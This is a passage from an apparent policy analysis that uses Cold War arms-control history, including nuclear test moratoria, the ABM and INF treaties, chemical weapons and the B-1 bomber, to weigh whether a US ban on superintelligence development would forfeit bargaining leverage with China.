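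President Bill Clinton gave up the option to test almost at once. In the spring of 1993 officials asked his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests. Von Hippel, who attended the meeting where she heard the arguments, recalls that few of the proposals met the law's conditions. The only new safety feature proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, which the Navy didn't want, and the laboratories did not seem to have specific worries about reliability. After O'Leary showed she was unconvinced, one laboratory director suggested in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing as for testing.

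On 3 July 1993 Clinton announced that the United States would not use its 15 nuclear tests, because testing would encourage other countries to test too. If another state broke the moratorium, he would order preparations for new tests and ask Congress to approve them. The nuclear laboratories received their funding, which paid for powerful computers and a $3.5 billion laser facility. A government that banned superintelligence might similarly have to pay AI companies, or give their researchers other work, to reduce pressure to repeal the ban.

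Congress also paid to keep the option of testing open. A provision reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2531* set aside $211 million in 1994 for maintaining the Nevada test site and the ability to resume underground explosions. The same provision forbids spending anything to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere. Congress thus made underground testing easier to restart than atmospheric testing, and it could make a similar distinction between kinds of AI work.

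### The rush before the treaty

China did not join the halt. American satellites detected preparations for a Chinese test in September 1993, and China carried it out on 5 October. Clinton ordered preparations for American testing, as he had promised, but never asked Congress to approve a test. China tested six more times, finishing on 29 July 1996, and France conducted six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. None of these tests affected the American cut-off, because only foreign tests after 30 September 1996 counted under the law.

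The halt also had a vague boundary, because the law did not define what counted as a test. Some scientists wanted to keep conducting hydronuclear experiments, which release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The Congressional Record shows that Exon and Hatfield tried in 1995 to remove a programme of such experiments from a defence bill. That August, Clinton decided to seek a treaty that allowed no nuclear yield.

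Negotiators in Geneva worked on that treaty for more than two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the American cut-off, and Clinton and China both signed that day. It bans all nuclear explosions, sets up a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations, and allows on-site inspections if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree.

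The American halt to testing did not keep inspections out of the deal. Unlike in the biological case, the United States could still legally resume testing if the talks failed, and Russia had by then accepted inspections in several other treaties. The case does not show which difference mattered more.

The amendment's deadline probably helped hurry the talks, but it was not the only one. In 1995 the nuclear powers had promised to finish a test ban by 1996, as part of a decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. China and France had also completed the tests they wanted. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests by 1992, according to War on the Rocks, and it was better placed than any other country to replace explosions with computer simulation.

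For AI, China's behaviour is the most worrying part of this history. China was behind the United States, kept testing for almost four years after the United States stopped, and signed once it had what it wanted. Its seven extra tests did not let it overtake the United States. But in AI, China may be only eight months behind, so a rival that kept working for four years after the leader stopped would probably be ahead when it signed.

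### India's tests and the Senate's vote

The amendment lifted its ban on testing as soon as any foreign state tested, so the ban ended on 11 May 1998, when India exploded several nuclear devices. Pakistan tested later that month. The amendment now allowed Clinton to resume testing, but he did not, even though the ban had been in full force for only 19 months.

Under the version of the amendment that the Senate passed in August 1992, tests by India and Pakistan would not have lifted the American ban. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* records that this version made an exception only for a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. Neither India nor Pakistan belonged to it. Congress broadened the condition before the final vote, which let a country that was not a rival of the United States end the ban. An AI ban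 would be just as fragile if the law lifted it whenever any foreign state trained a forbidden system.

The broad condition does have an advantage, since everybody agreed that India had tested. The narrow version might have left Americans arguing about whether Russia had tested. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) recounts that in 2020 the State Department concluded that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, but did not know how many. In response, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* cites a senior American official's 2015 testimony that only North Korea had tested with a yield this century. The amendment did not name anyone to settle such a dispute. The anti-satellite law had given that job to the president, but in 1992 the president was the person Congress was trying to restrain.

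The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the test-ban treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required two thirds of the senators voting. Von Hippel describes how Senator Jon Kyl had secretly gathered commitments to vote against the treaty. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its warheads reliable without tests. They also argued that the United States would obey the treaty while others did not.

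Clinton kept the testing moratorium as policy after the Senate vote, so the United States still had its own halt but not the treaty's inspections, which cannot begin until 44 named states have ratified. Critics expect a domestic AI ban to produce the same combination. In the test-ban case, American negotiators had already won the inspections, but the treaty's opponents blocked ratification.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. China has signed but not ratified it. North Korea is the only state known to have conducted nuclear explosions since 1998. It conducted six between 2006 and 2017.

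### Testing policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries because of their testing programmes. It was unclear what he meant. He gave the order to the Department of War, his name for the Defense Department, but the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Some listeners thought he meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the United States was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

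The 1992 wording no longer prevented Trump from testing nuclear weapons, because India had triggered its exception for foreign tests after the 1996 cut-off. Congress moved the sentence into the section of the US Code on nuclear weapons in 2003 and rewrote the section in 2013, according to notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, but many foreign tests had taken place since the cut-off by then.

Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends the order in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (2025). He argues that Russia has probably improved its weapons through secret tests, while the United States gave up the same benefits by keeping to zero yield. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), an article in Defense News, specialists replied that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, and would learn more because they have more catching up to do. On this view,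 the testing halt protects the American lead. A ban on AI development would not protect a lead in the same way unless China also stopped.

Since then the administration has also tried to learn more about what its rivals are doing. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American warhead programme, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a nuclear test in a large cavity, which muffles the shock waves. China is alleged to have used this method in secret. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was seeking an arrangement for the United States and China to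 visit each other's nuclear sites. The United States was still negotiating for access to Chinese facilities thirty years after it signed a treaty that provided for inspections.

### Statutes, statements and conditions

| Halt | Form | Condition | What the rival did | How long the halt lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Soviet decree, then statements by both sides | The other side's restraint | Stopped after seven months | Almost three years once mutual |
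| Biological weapons, 1969 | Presidential statement and directive | None | Signed a treaty and cheated | Still in force |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | Statement | Longer if the United States stopped | Kept testing | 19 months |
| Anti-satellite tests, 1985 | Yearly statute | No Soviet test | Had already stopped | About three years |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1991 | Statement | None for the first year | Stopped after a year | No acknowledged test since |
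| American nuclear tests, 1992 | Statute | No foreign test after September 1996 | Russia had stopped; China tested until 1996 | 34 years so far |

Halts required by statute have not clearly lasted longer than halts that were only announced. Nixon's decision has lasted longest, and it began as a speech, though a treaty later reinforced it. The 1992 amendment fully prohibited American nuclear tests for only about 28 months, nine at the beginning and 19 after the cut-off. For the rest of the 34 years, the halt has depended on presidents choosing not to test.

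The two American statutes mattered most when the president disagreed with them. Reagan wanted to test his anti-satellite missile and Bush wanted to continue nuclear tests, but both obeyed. A Congress that banned superintelligence in 2027 would also be restraining an unwilling president, so these are encouraging precedents. However, Congress was able to stop Reagan and Bush by withholding money from government programmes. AI companies have their own money, and a president who wanted them to continue could decline to enforce the ban, as Trump did with the TikTok law.

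Conditions seem to have helped supporters win votes at home more than they changed the rival's behaviour. The Soviet Union or Russia had already stopped testing before Congress passed either law. China faced a conditional American halt after 1992 and tested anyway, knowing that its tests before the cut-off would carry no penalty. The threat to resume was also weak, since Clinton did not resume testing after China's test in 1993 or India's in 1998. If a ban on superintelligence lapsed, by contrast, companies could resume work without a president's order.

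The Soviet halts show that stopping first can work even when the rival's leader is unmoved. Reagan and Bush both refused to stop nuclear tests, but the Soviet moratorium of 1991 gave members of Congress a reason to overrule Bush. China has no independent legislature that could overrule Xi, so an American ban would have to persuade the Party leadership itself, perhaps with help from Chinese scientists who share the concern.

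Nearly all these halts support the suspicion that states give up what they value least. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 and 1985 after finishing a round of work, Nixon renounced weapons his advisers thought nearly useless, and the United States ended nuclear tests after conducting more than a thousand. Bidgood and Revill conclude that such steps may be more viable once development has levelled off. AI development has not levelled off, so a US ban would be a much greater sacrifice and therefore better evidence that the United States meant it. But China might still refuse to stop while it was trying to catch up, as Reagan did in 1985.

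## Arms programmes kept to be traded

During the Cold War the United States kept several weapons programmes going partly so that it could trade them for Soviet concessions. If a state loses leverage by stopping first, these programmes should have won concessions that a halt would not have. To test this, we need to know in each case what Washington kept and demanded, what Moscow gave in return, and what was lost by waiting.

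### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In early 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system with nuclear-armed interceptors at 12 sites. It was meant to protect American missile silos and to stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack. The Senate nearly ended the programme on 6 August, when an amendment to stop all spending on it tied 50 to 50. The tie had already defeated the amendment when Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. Another amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, failed 51 to 49 the same day.

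*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes how Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to trade the Safeguard anti-ballistic missile (ABM) programme for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. In January 1970 the State Department warned that if Congress refused to continue the programme, the Soviet incentive to accept mutual ABM limits might fall "almost to the vanishing point". Critics of a domestic AI ban similarly argue that it would weaken China's incentive to accept mutual limits.

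In April 1970 the United States proposed that each country defend only its capital. Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped him to ask Congress for more sites. But in August the Soviet delegation firmly endorsed the idea. This embarrassed the administration, which was asking Congress to pay for sites in the Great Plains that such a deal would forbid. In March 1971 the administration proposed that the United States have four sites and the Soviet Union one, which Soviet delegates thought absurd. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites", but he stuck to them because the administration had requested them from Congress and because they put pressure on Moscow. Washington therefore held on to its bargaining chip for more than a year, even though the Soviet Union had already accepted a trade.

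The delay may still have won a Soviet concession. The Soviet Union had begun to favour an agreement on missile defences alone, but in May 1971 it agreed to negotiate a freeze on offensive missiles at the same time. The two governments signed both agreements in Moscow a year later. The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. The other agreement was a five-year freeze on the number of land-based and submarine launchers for long-range missiles.

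The Soviet Union was building such missiles quickly, while the United States had no plans for more launchers until the late 1970s. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office wrote for the summit, estimated that without the freeze the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years. The agreement held it to 62. The notes concede that the Soviets may not have intended to build more land-based missiles anyway.

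The United States gave up very little in return. According to the notes, Congress would not have approved the full Safeguard system "under any circumstances", and the four-site version tended to win support only as a bargaining chip. Kissinger's staff had estimated that four sites would save only about ten more missiles from a heavy Soviet attack than no defence. Safeguard cost about $6 billion. The Army completed only one site, and Congress closed it soon after it opened.

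Safeguard is the best evidence for keeping a programme to trade, although participants disagree about how much each side wanted limits on missile defence. Lebedev (1986), a Soviet military expert at the talks, recalled in an interview that both delegations started with offensive weapons and came to see missile defence as the main problem. Nazarkin (2021) writes that the Americans were the ones who mainly wanted ABM limits, because the Soviet Union was making progress in missile defence. If so, the Soviet system was also a bargaining chip. American intelligence analysts noticed in 1970 that Moscow had scaled back its defences, probably because a determined attack could defeat them. The Soviet Union might therefore have accepted ABM limits even if the Senate had killed Safeguard. But it would have had less reason to accept the freeze on offensive missiles, which is the concession Safeguard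 did most to secure.

The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it appealed to people who wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an American advantage. Moscow also benefited. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) cites the Soviet general Nikolai Detinov as saying that the treaty freed resources for the next generation of Soviet multiple-warhead missiles.

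### NATO's missiles in Europe

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles there, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles. It also offered talks "to obviate the need" for them, in the words of NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979). According to German History in Documents and Images' *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (1979), deployment would begin in 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20s by then. Like a conditional law, the decision gave the Soviet Union a deadline and a way to avoid the penalty.

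The threat alone did not produce an agreement. Talks opened in November 1981, and President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind. Moscow wanted to count British and French weapons too. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have cut the SS-20s and cancelled the Pershing II, but both governments rejected it. The West German parliament approved the deployment in November 1983, the first missiles arrived, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

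The Soviet government returned to arms talks in early 1985, after Reagan's re-election. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, suggests that the prospect of four more years of Reagan drew it back. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's missile bases and keep inspectors permanently outside one of its missile factories. The United States got nearly everything it had asked for in 1981, as well as intrusive inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

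This approach brought NATO two years of failed talks, mass protests, and a very tense period in 1983, when the Soviet Union also suspended talks on long-range weapons. NATO had to carry out its threat before it got a treaty.

The 1987 deal also depended on Gorbachev. Arms Control Wonk (2013) recalls that it surprised almost everybody. Gorbachev dropped his demand to count British and French weapons, and he stopped insisting that Reagan first limit his planned missile defences in space. In the same period he halted nuclear tests and chemical weapons production without getting an American halt in return, so he might have made generous concessions on missiles too. But he could not have traded the SS-20s for the removal of Pershings if NATO had never deployed them. Without the Pershings, NATO might still have got deep cuts from him, but probably not such a favourable exchange.

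### Binary chemical weapons

The United States stopped making chemical weapons in 1969 but kept its stocks. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* says Washington hoped that the Soviet Union would stop too, but it did not. The Reagan administration then asked for binary weapons, which hold two less dangerous chemicals that combine into a nerve agent after firing. Congress agreed, with conditions, because the Soviet Union had built up huge stocks while the United States was producing none.

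Gorbachev announced in 1987 that Soviet production of chemical weapons had ended. American production resumed on 16 December that year, less than a week after he and Reagan had agreed at a summit to negotiate a worldwide ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*. By then, each country had tried stopping first without persuading the other to stop.

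On 1 June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The Soviet Union had perhaps 40,000 tons and the United States 25,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could watch the destruction but had to take each country's word for how much it had at the start. In the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* (1990), Charles Flowerree, a former American negotiator, described the central exchange. The United States gave up production, and in return the Soviet Union let it keep 500 tons, about 2% of the American arsenal, until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined a worldwide ban.

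That was a small concession by the Soviet Union, and in May 1991 Bush dropped the US demand to keep the 2%. The 1990 agreement never entered into force, and the worldwide convention of 1993 superseded it.

The United States may also have traded a binary weapons programme that was about to end and so was worth little as a bargaining chip. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword* argued that the weapons kept failing the Pentagon's own tests, that European allies had rejected them and that Congress had effectively stopped them.

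The Soviet case is more useful to a country thinking of stopping first. Moscow had already halted production and still had to make a concession to get an American halt. But it could bargain because it had large stocks to destroy and Washington valued its agreement to the 2%.

### The B-1 bomber

On 30 June 1977 President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1, a supersonic bomber meant to replace the B-52. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The Air Force had wanted 244 of the aircraft for nearly $25 billion, and the government had spent or committed $3.9 billion, according to The Michigan Daily's *Carter halts B-1 production* (1977). Carter said that cruise missiles launched from B-52s could do the job for less.

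Critics said at once that Carter had given away a bargaining chip by cancelling the B-1 bomber. Senator Bob Dole told reporters that the decision signalled an American position of "weakness, not strength" in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), according to his office's *Dole Says Carter B-1 Decision Jeopardizes U.S. Security and SALT Position* (1977). The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* quotes an editor who thought Soviet leaders must be astonished that Carter had not asked for a concession in return.

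Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him in *An Analysis of Your Upcoming Decision on Production of the B–1* that a halt "probably won't have much impact on SALT", because Soviet planners seemed to have got used to the idea that the United States would deploy either the B-1 or long-range cruise missiles. He favoured a delay, so he had a reason to play down its effect on the talks, but the Soviet response supports him. The Soviet news agency Tass complained that Carter's "militaristic plans" had made arms limits harder to reach. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* explained that Moscow feared American cruise missiles more than any other weapon, and Carter had just ordered the Pentagon to speed up work on them.

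Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT II treaty two years later. Nobody can know whether keeping the B-1 would have won better terms. The case supports Dole only if the Soviet Union would have made concessions to stop the bomber while a more frightening weapon took its place. It is also a poor guide to a ban on superintelligence, because Carter moved the American effort from one weapon to another rather than ending it. The closest AI equivalent would be a president stopping one company's largest training run and giving the money to its competitor.

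### Chips that nobody traded

An arms programme works as a bargaining chip only if the rival believes its owner will complete it, so it needs money, staff and supporters, who then have reasons to oppose a trade. Brzezinski gave Carter figures on this for the B-1 bomber in *Some Additional Observations On The B–1 Production Decision*. In 1977 about 35,000 people were working on the bomber, and three aircraft existed. After two more years there would be more than 50,000 workers and 15 to 20 aircraft, so if Carter might ever want to stop, it would be far easier to do so immediately. The programme had contractors in 48 states, and the House had voted 243 to 178 that same week to build five more aircraft. According to Responsible Statecraft, Carter managed to cancel it partly because the Air Force was unenthusiastic.

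The long-range cruise missile had more determined supporters. Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop it in 1973, partly as something to trade in SALT, and later complained that the military had become too attached to give it up. By 1977 the United States thought it needed the missile, which had become Carter's main reason for cancelling the B-1 bomber. American negotiators had offered to limit the range of air-launched cruise missiles to about 1,500 miles, and Time magazine expected the Air Force and its allies in Congress to press for a longer range. The Soviet Union deployed its own long-range air-launched cruise missile in the 1980s.

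The history of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) shows more clearly how a rival can catch up. They let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Burr reports that some American agencies wanted to ban MIRVs in 1969, when the United States had tested them and the Soviet Union had not. Kissinger told Nixon that a ban would leave the United States too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet attack.

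According to the briefing notes, the two countries then made incompatible proposals. The United States wanted to limit testing and deployment, while the Soviet Union wanted to limit production and deployment, without inspectors. A ban on tests would have preserved the American lead, and a ban on production would have let Soviet engineers catch up by testing. Goldstein and Salib expect the same dispute over AI, with the leader wanting to keep its lead and the follower refusing to accept second place.

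Kissinger's office was pleased to have stopped some Soviet programmes "while we continue our own programs", and expected MIRVs to roughly double the number of warheads on American land-based missiles. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970 and declined to trade away its advantage, which lasted until the Soviet Union deployed its own in about 1975. The Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and Pentagon officials soon worried that they could destroy American missiles in their silos.

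### The remembered trades

| Programme | What the United States wanted | What the Soviet Union gave | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Limits on offensive missiles | A five-year freeze on launchers | About $6 billion |
| Missiles in Europe | Removal of the SS-20s | All missiles of that class, with inspections | Two years of failed talks, then deployment |
| Binary weapons | Large cuts and a small reserve | Both, though the reserve soon lost its value | A disputed weapon that Congress was abandoning |
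| B-1 | Nothing | Nothing | $3.9 billion spent or committed |
| MIRVs | Limits that kept the American lead | No limits in 1972, then its own MIRVs | Greater danger to American missiles |
| Cruise missiles | Something to trade in SALT | Some limits in SALT II, then its own missiles | A chip that became hard to give up |

Historians and officials remember the bargaining chips that were traded because those trades produced treaties. If nobody trades a chip, it becomes an ordinary weapon and people forget that it was meant to be traded. A reader who knew only about the first three programmes would therefore think that bargaining chips usually work.

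The 1972 briefing notes give a fairer sample because they were written before anyone knew the results. They list programmes that they say should encourage the Soviet Union to negotiate in the next round. These include a new missile submarine, a new missile for it, a better defence for missile silos, the B-1 bomber and more MIRVs. The United States built the submarine, now called Trident, and its missile, and deployed more MIRVs. It never deployed the silo defence, and Carter cancelled the B-1 without a trade. The United States gave up none of the five for a specific Soviet concession in SALT II.

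These programmes could have influenced the talks without being traded. The prospect of new American weapons may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept equal limits on long-range missiles and bombers in 1974. But a negotiator who says he will give up a programme in exchange for the right concessions is making a stronger claim, and that claim proved false in most of the cases listed.

Steve Weber, a political scientist who studied ABM systems, MIRVs and anti-satellite weapons, concluded that only "enhanced contingent restraint" led the superpowers to cooperate. This roughly means holding back while making clear that a rival who does not hold back will face a strong response. A conditional law that delays the most dangerous work for a fixed period would be closer to this strategy than an unconditional ban or a programme that runs at full speed until the rival makes concessions, neither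 of which his finding supports.

The cases give moderate support to the charge that stopping first gives away leverage. The INF Treaty supports it best, since NATO's missiles were new and the Soviet Union wanted them gone enough to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Safeguard also supports it, but the programme worked as a bargaining chip even though half the Senate had voted to kill it. The B-1, which critics cite as the classic giveaway, barely supports it. In the trades over Safeguard and binary weapons, the United States gave up things it barely wanted, as states often did when they stopped first. Neither set of cases contains a clear example of a country trading away a technology that it expected to decide the contest.

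### Trading the capacity to build

NATO could deploy Pershing missiles in West Germany and destroy them a few years later. If the danger lies in building superintelligence at all, the United States cannot do the same with AI. By the time it had a finished system to trade, it would already have run the risk the deal was meant to prevent. China also could not be sure that the Americans had deleted every copy. The United States therefore has to bargain with its capacity to build superintelligence, meaning its data centers, AI chips and research teams, and its freedom to use them for that purpose.

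Judging by Safeguard, a state can trade a programme before completing it. The Soviet Union accepted tight ABM limits when no American site was working, and the US Army eventually finished one of the 12 planned sites. The missiles in Europe are a less encouraging precedent, because four years of plans and warnings produced no treaty. If Chinese leaders likewise waited for proof that the threat was real, the American AI programme would be most useful as a bargaining chip just when it was most dangerous to continue.

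Waiting is also riskier with AI. A negotiator can leave a missile programme half finished for a year without much danger, but an AI programme has to keep advancing or the lead shrinks. In the earlier invented example, a deal trading an American halt for inspections was worth 5 to the United States, and a ban that brought nothing in return was worth –3. Suppose that keeping the programme going gives a 40% chance of the deal and otherwise changes nothing. Waiting is then worth 2. But if a catastrophe counts as –100, waiting is better than the ban only if it adds less than about five percentage points to the risk of one. People who agree about the history of arms control could therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they estimate that added risk differently.

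A trade in capacity can also leave important capabilities unrestricted. The 1972 freeze counted launchers, which satellites could see, but let each side put more warheads on every missile. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recalls that Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued about numbers of weapons and neglected the race in technology. An agreement that counted data centers would have the same weakness, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. To get the restraint it bargained for, each country would also need some limit on research or training, which are harder to inspect than data centers.

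Domestic supporters are also a bigger obstacle to trading away AI development than they were for the B-1. The government was the bomber's only customer, so Carter could end production by declining to buy it. AI companies have their own customers and investors, so a president who had agreed to trade away their work would need legal power to stop it. Brzezinski's warning about the bomber's growing workforce applies more strongly to an industry whose products more than a billion people already use. If a president kept American AI development as a bargaining chip for several years, Congress might no longer let him trade it, and Chinese negotiators would know this.

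If the bargaining chip is capacity, a ban that leaves the data centers and research teams in place keeps some of it. Carter likewise kept the B-1 test aircraft flying in case he needed the bomber after all, and in 1981 Reagan ordered 100 of an improved version, the B-1B. The Air Force was still flying them in 2025, according to the National Security Journal.
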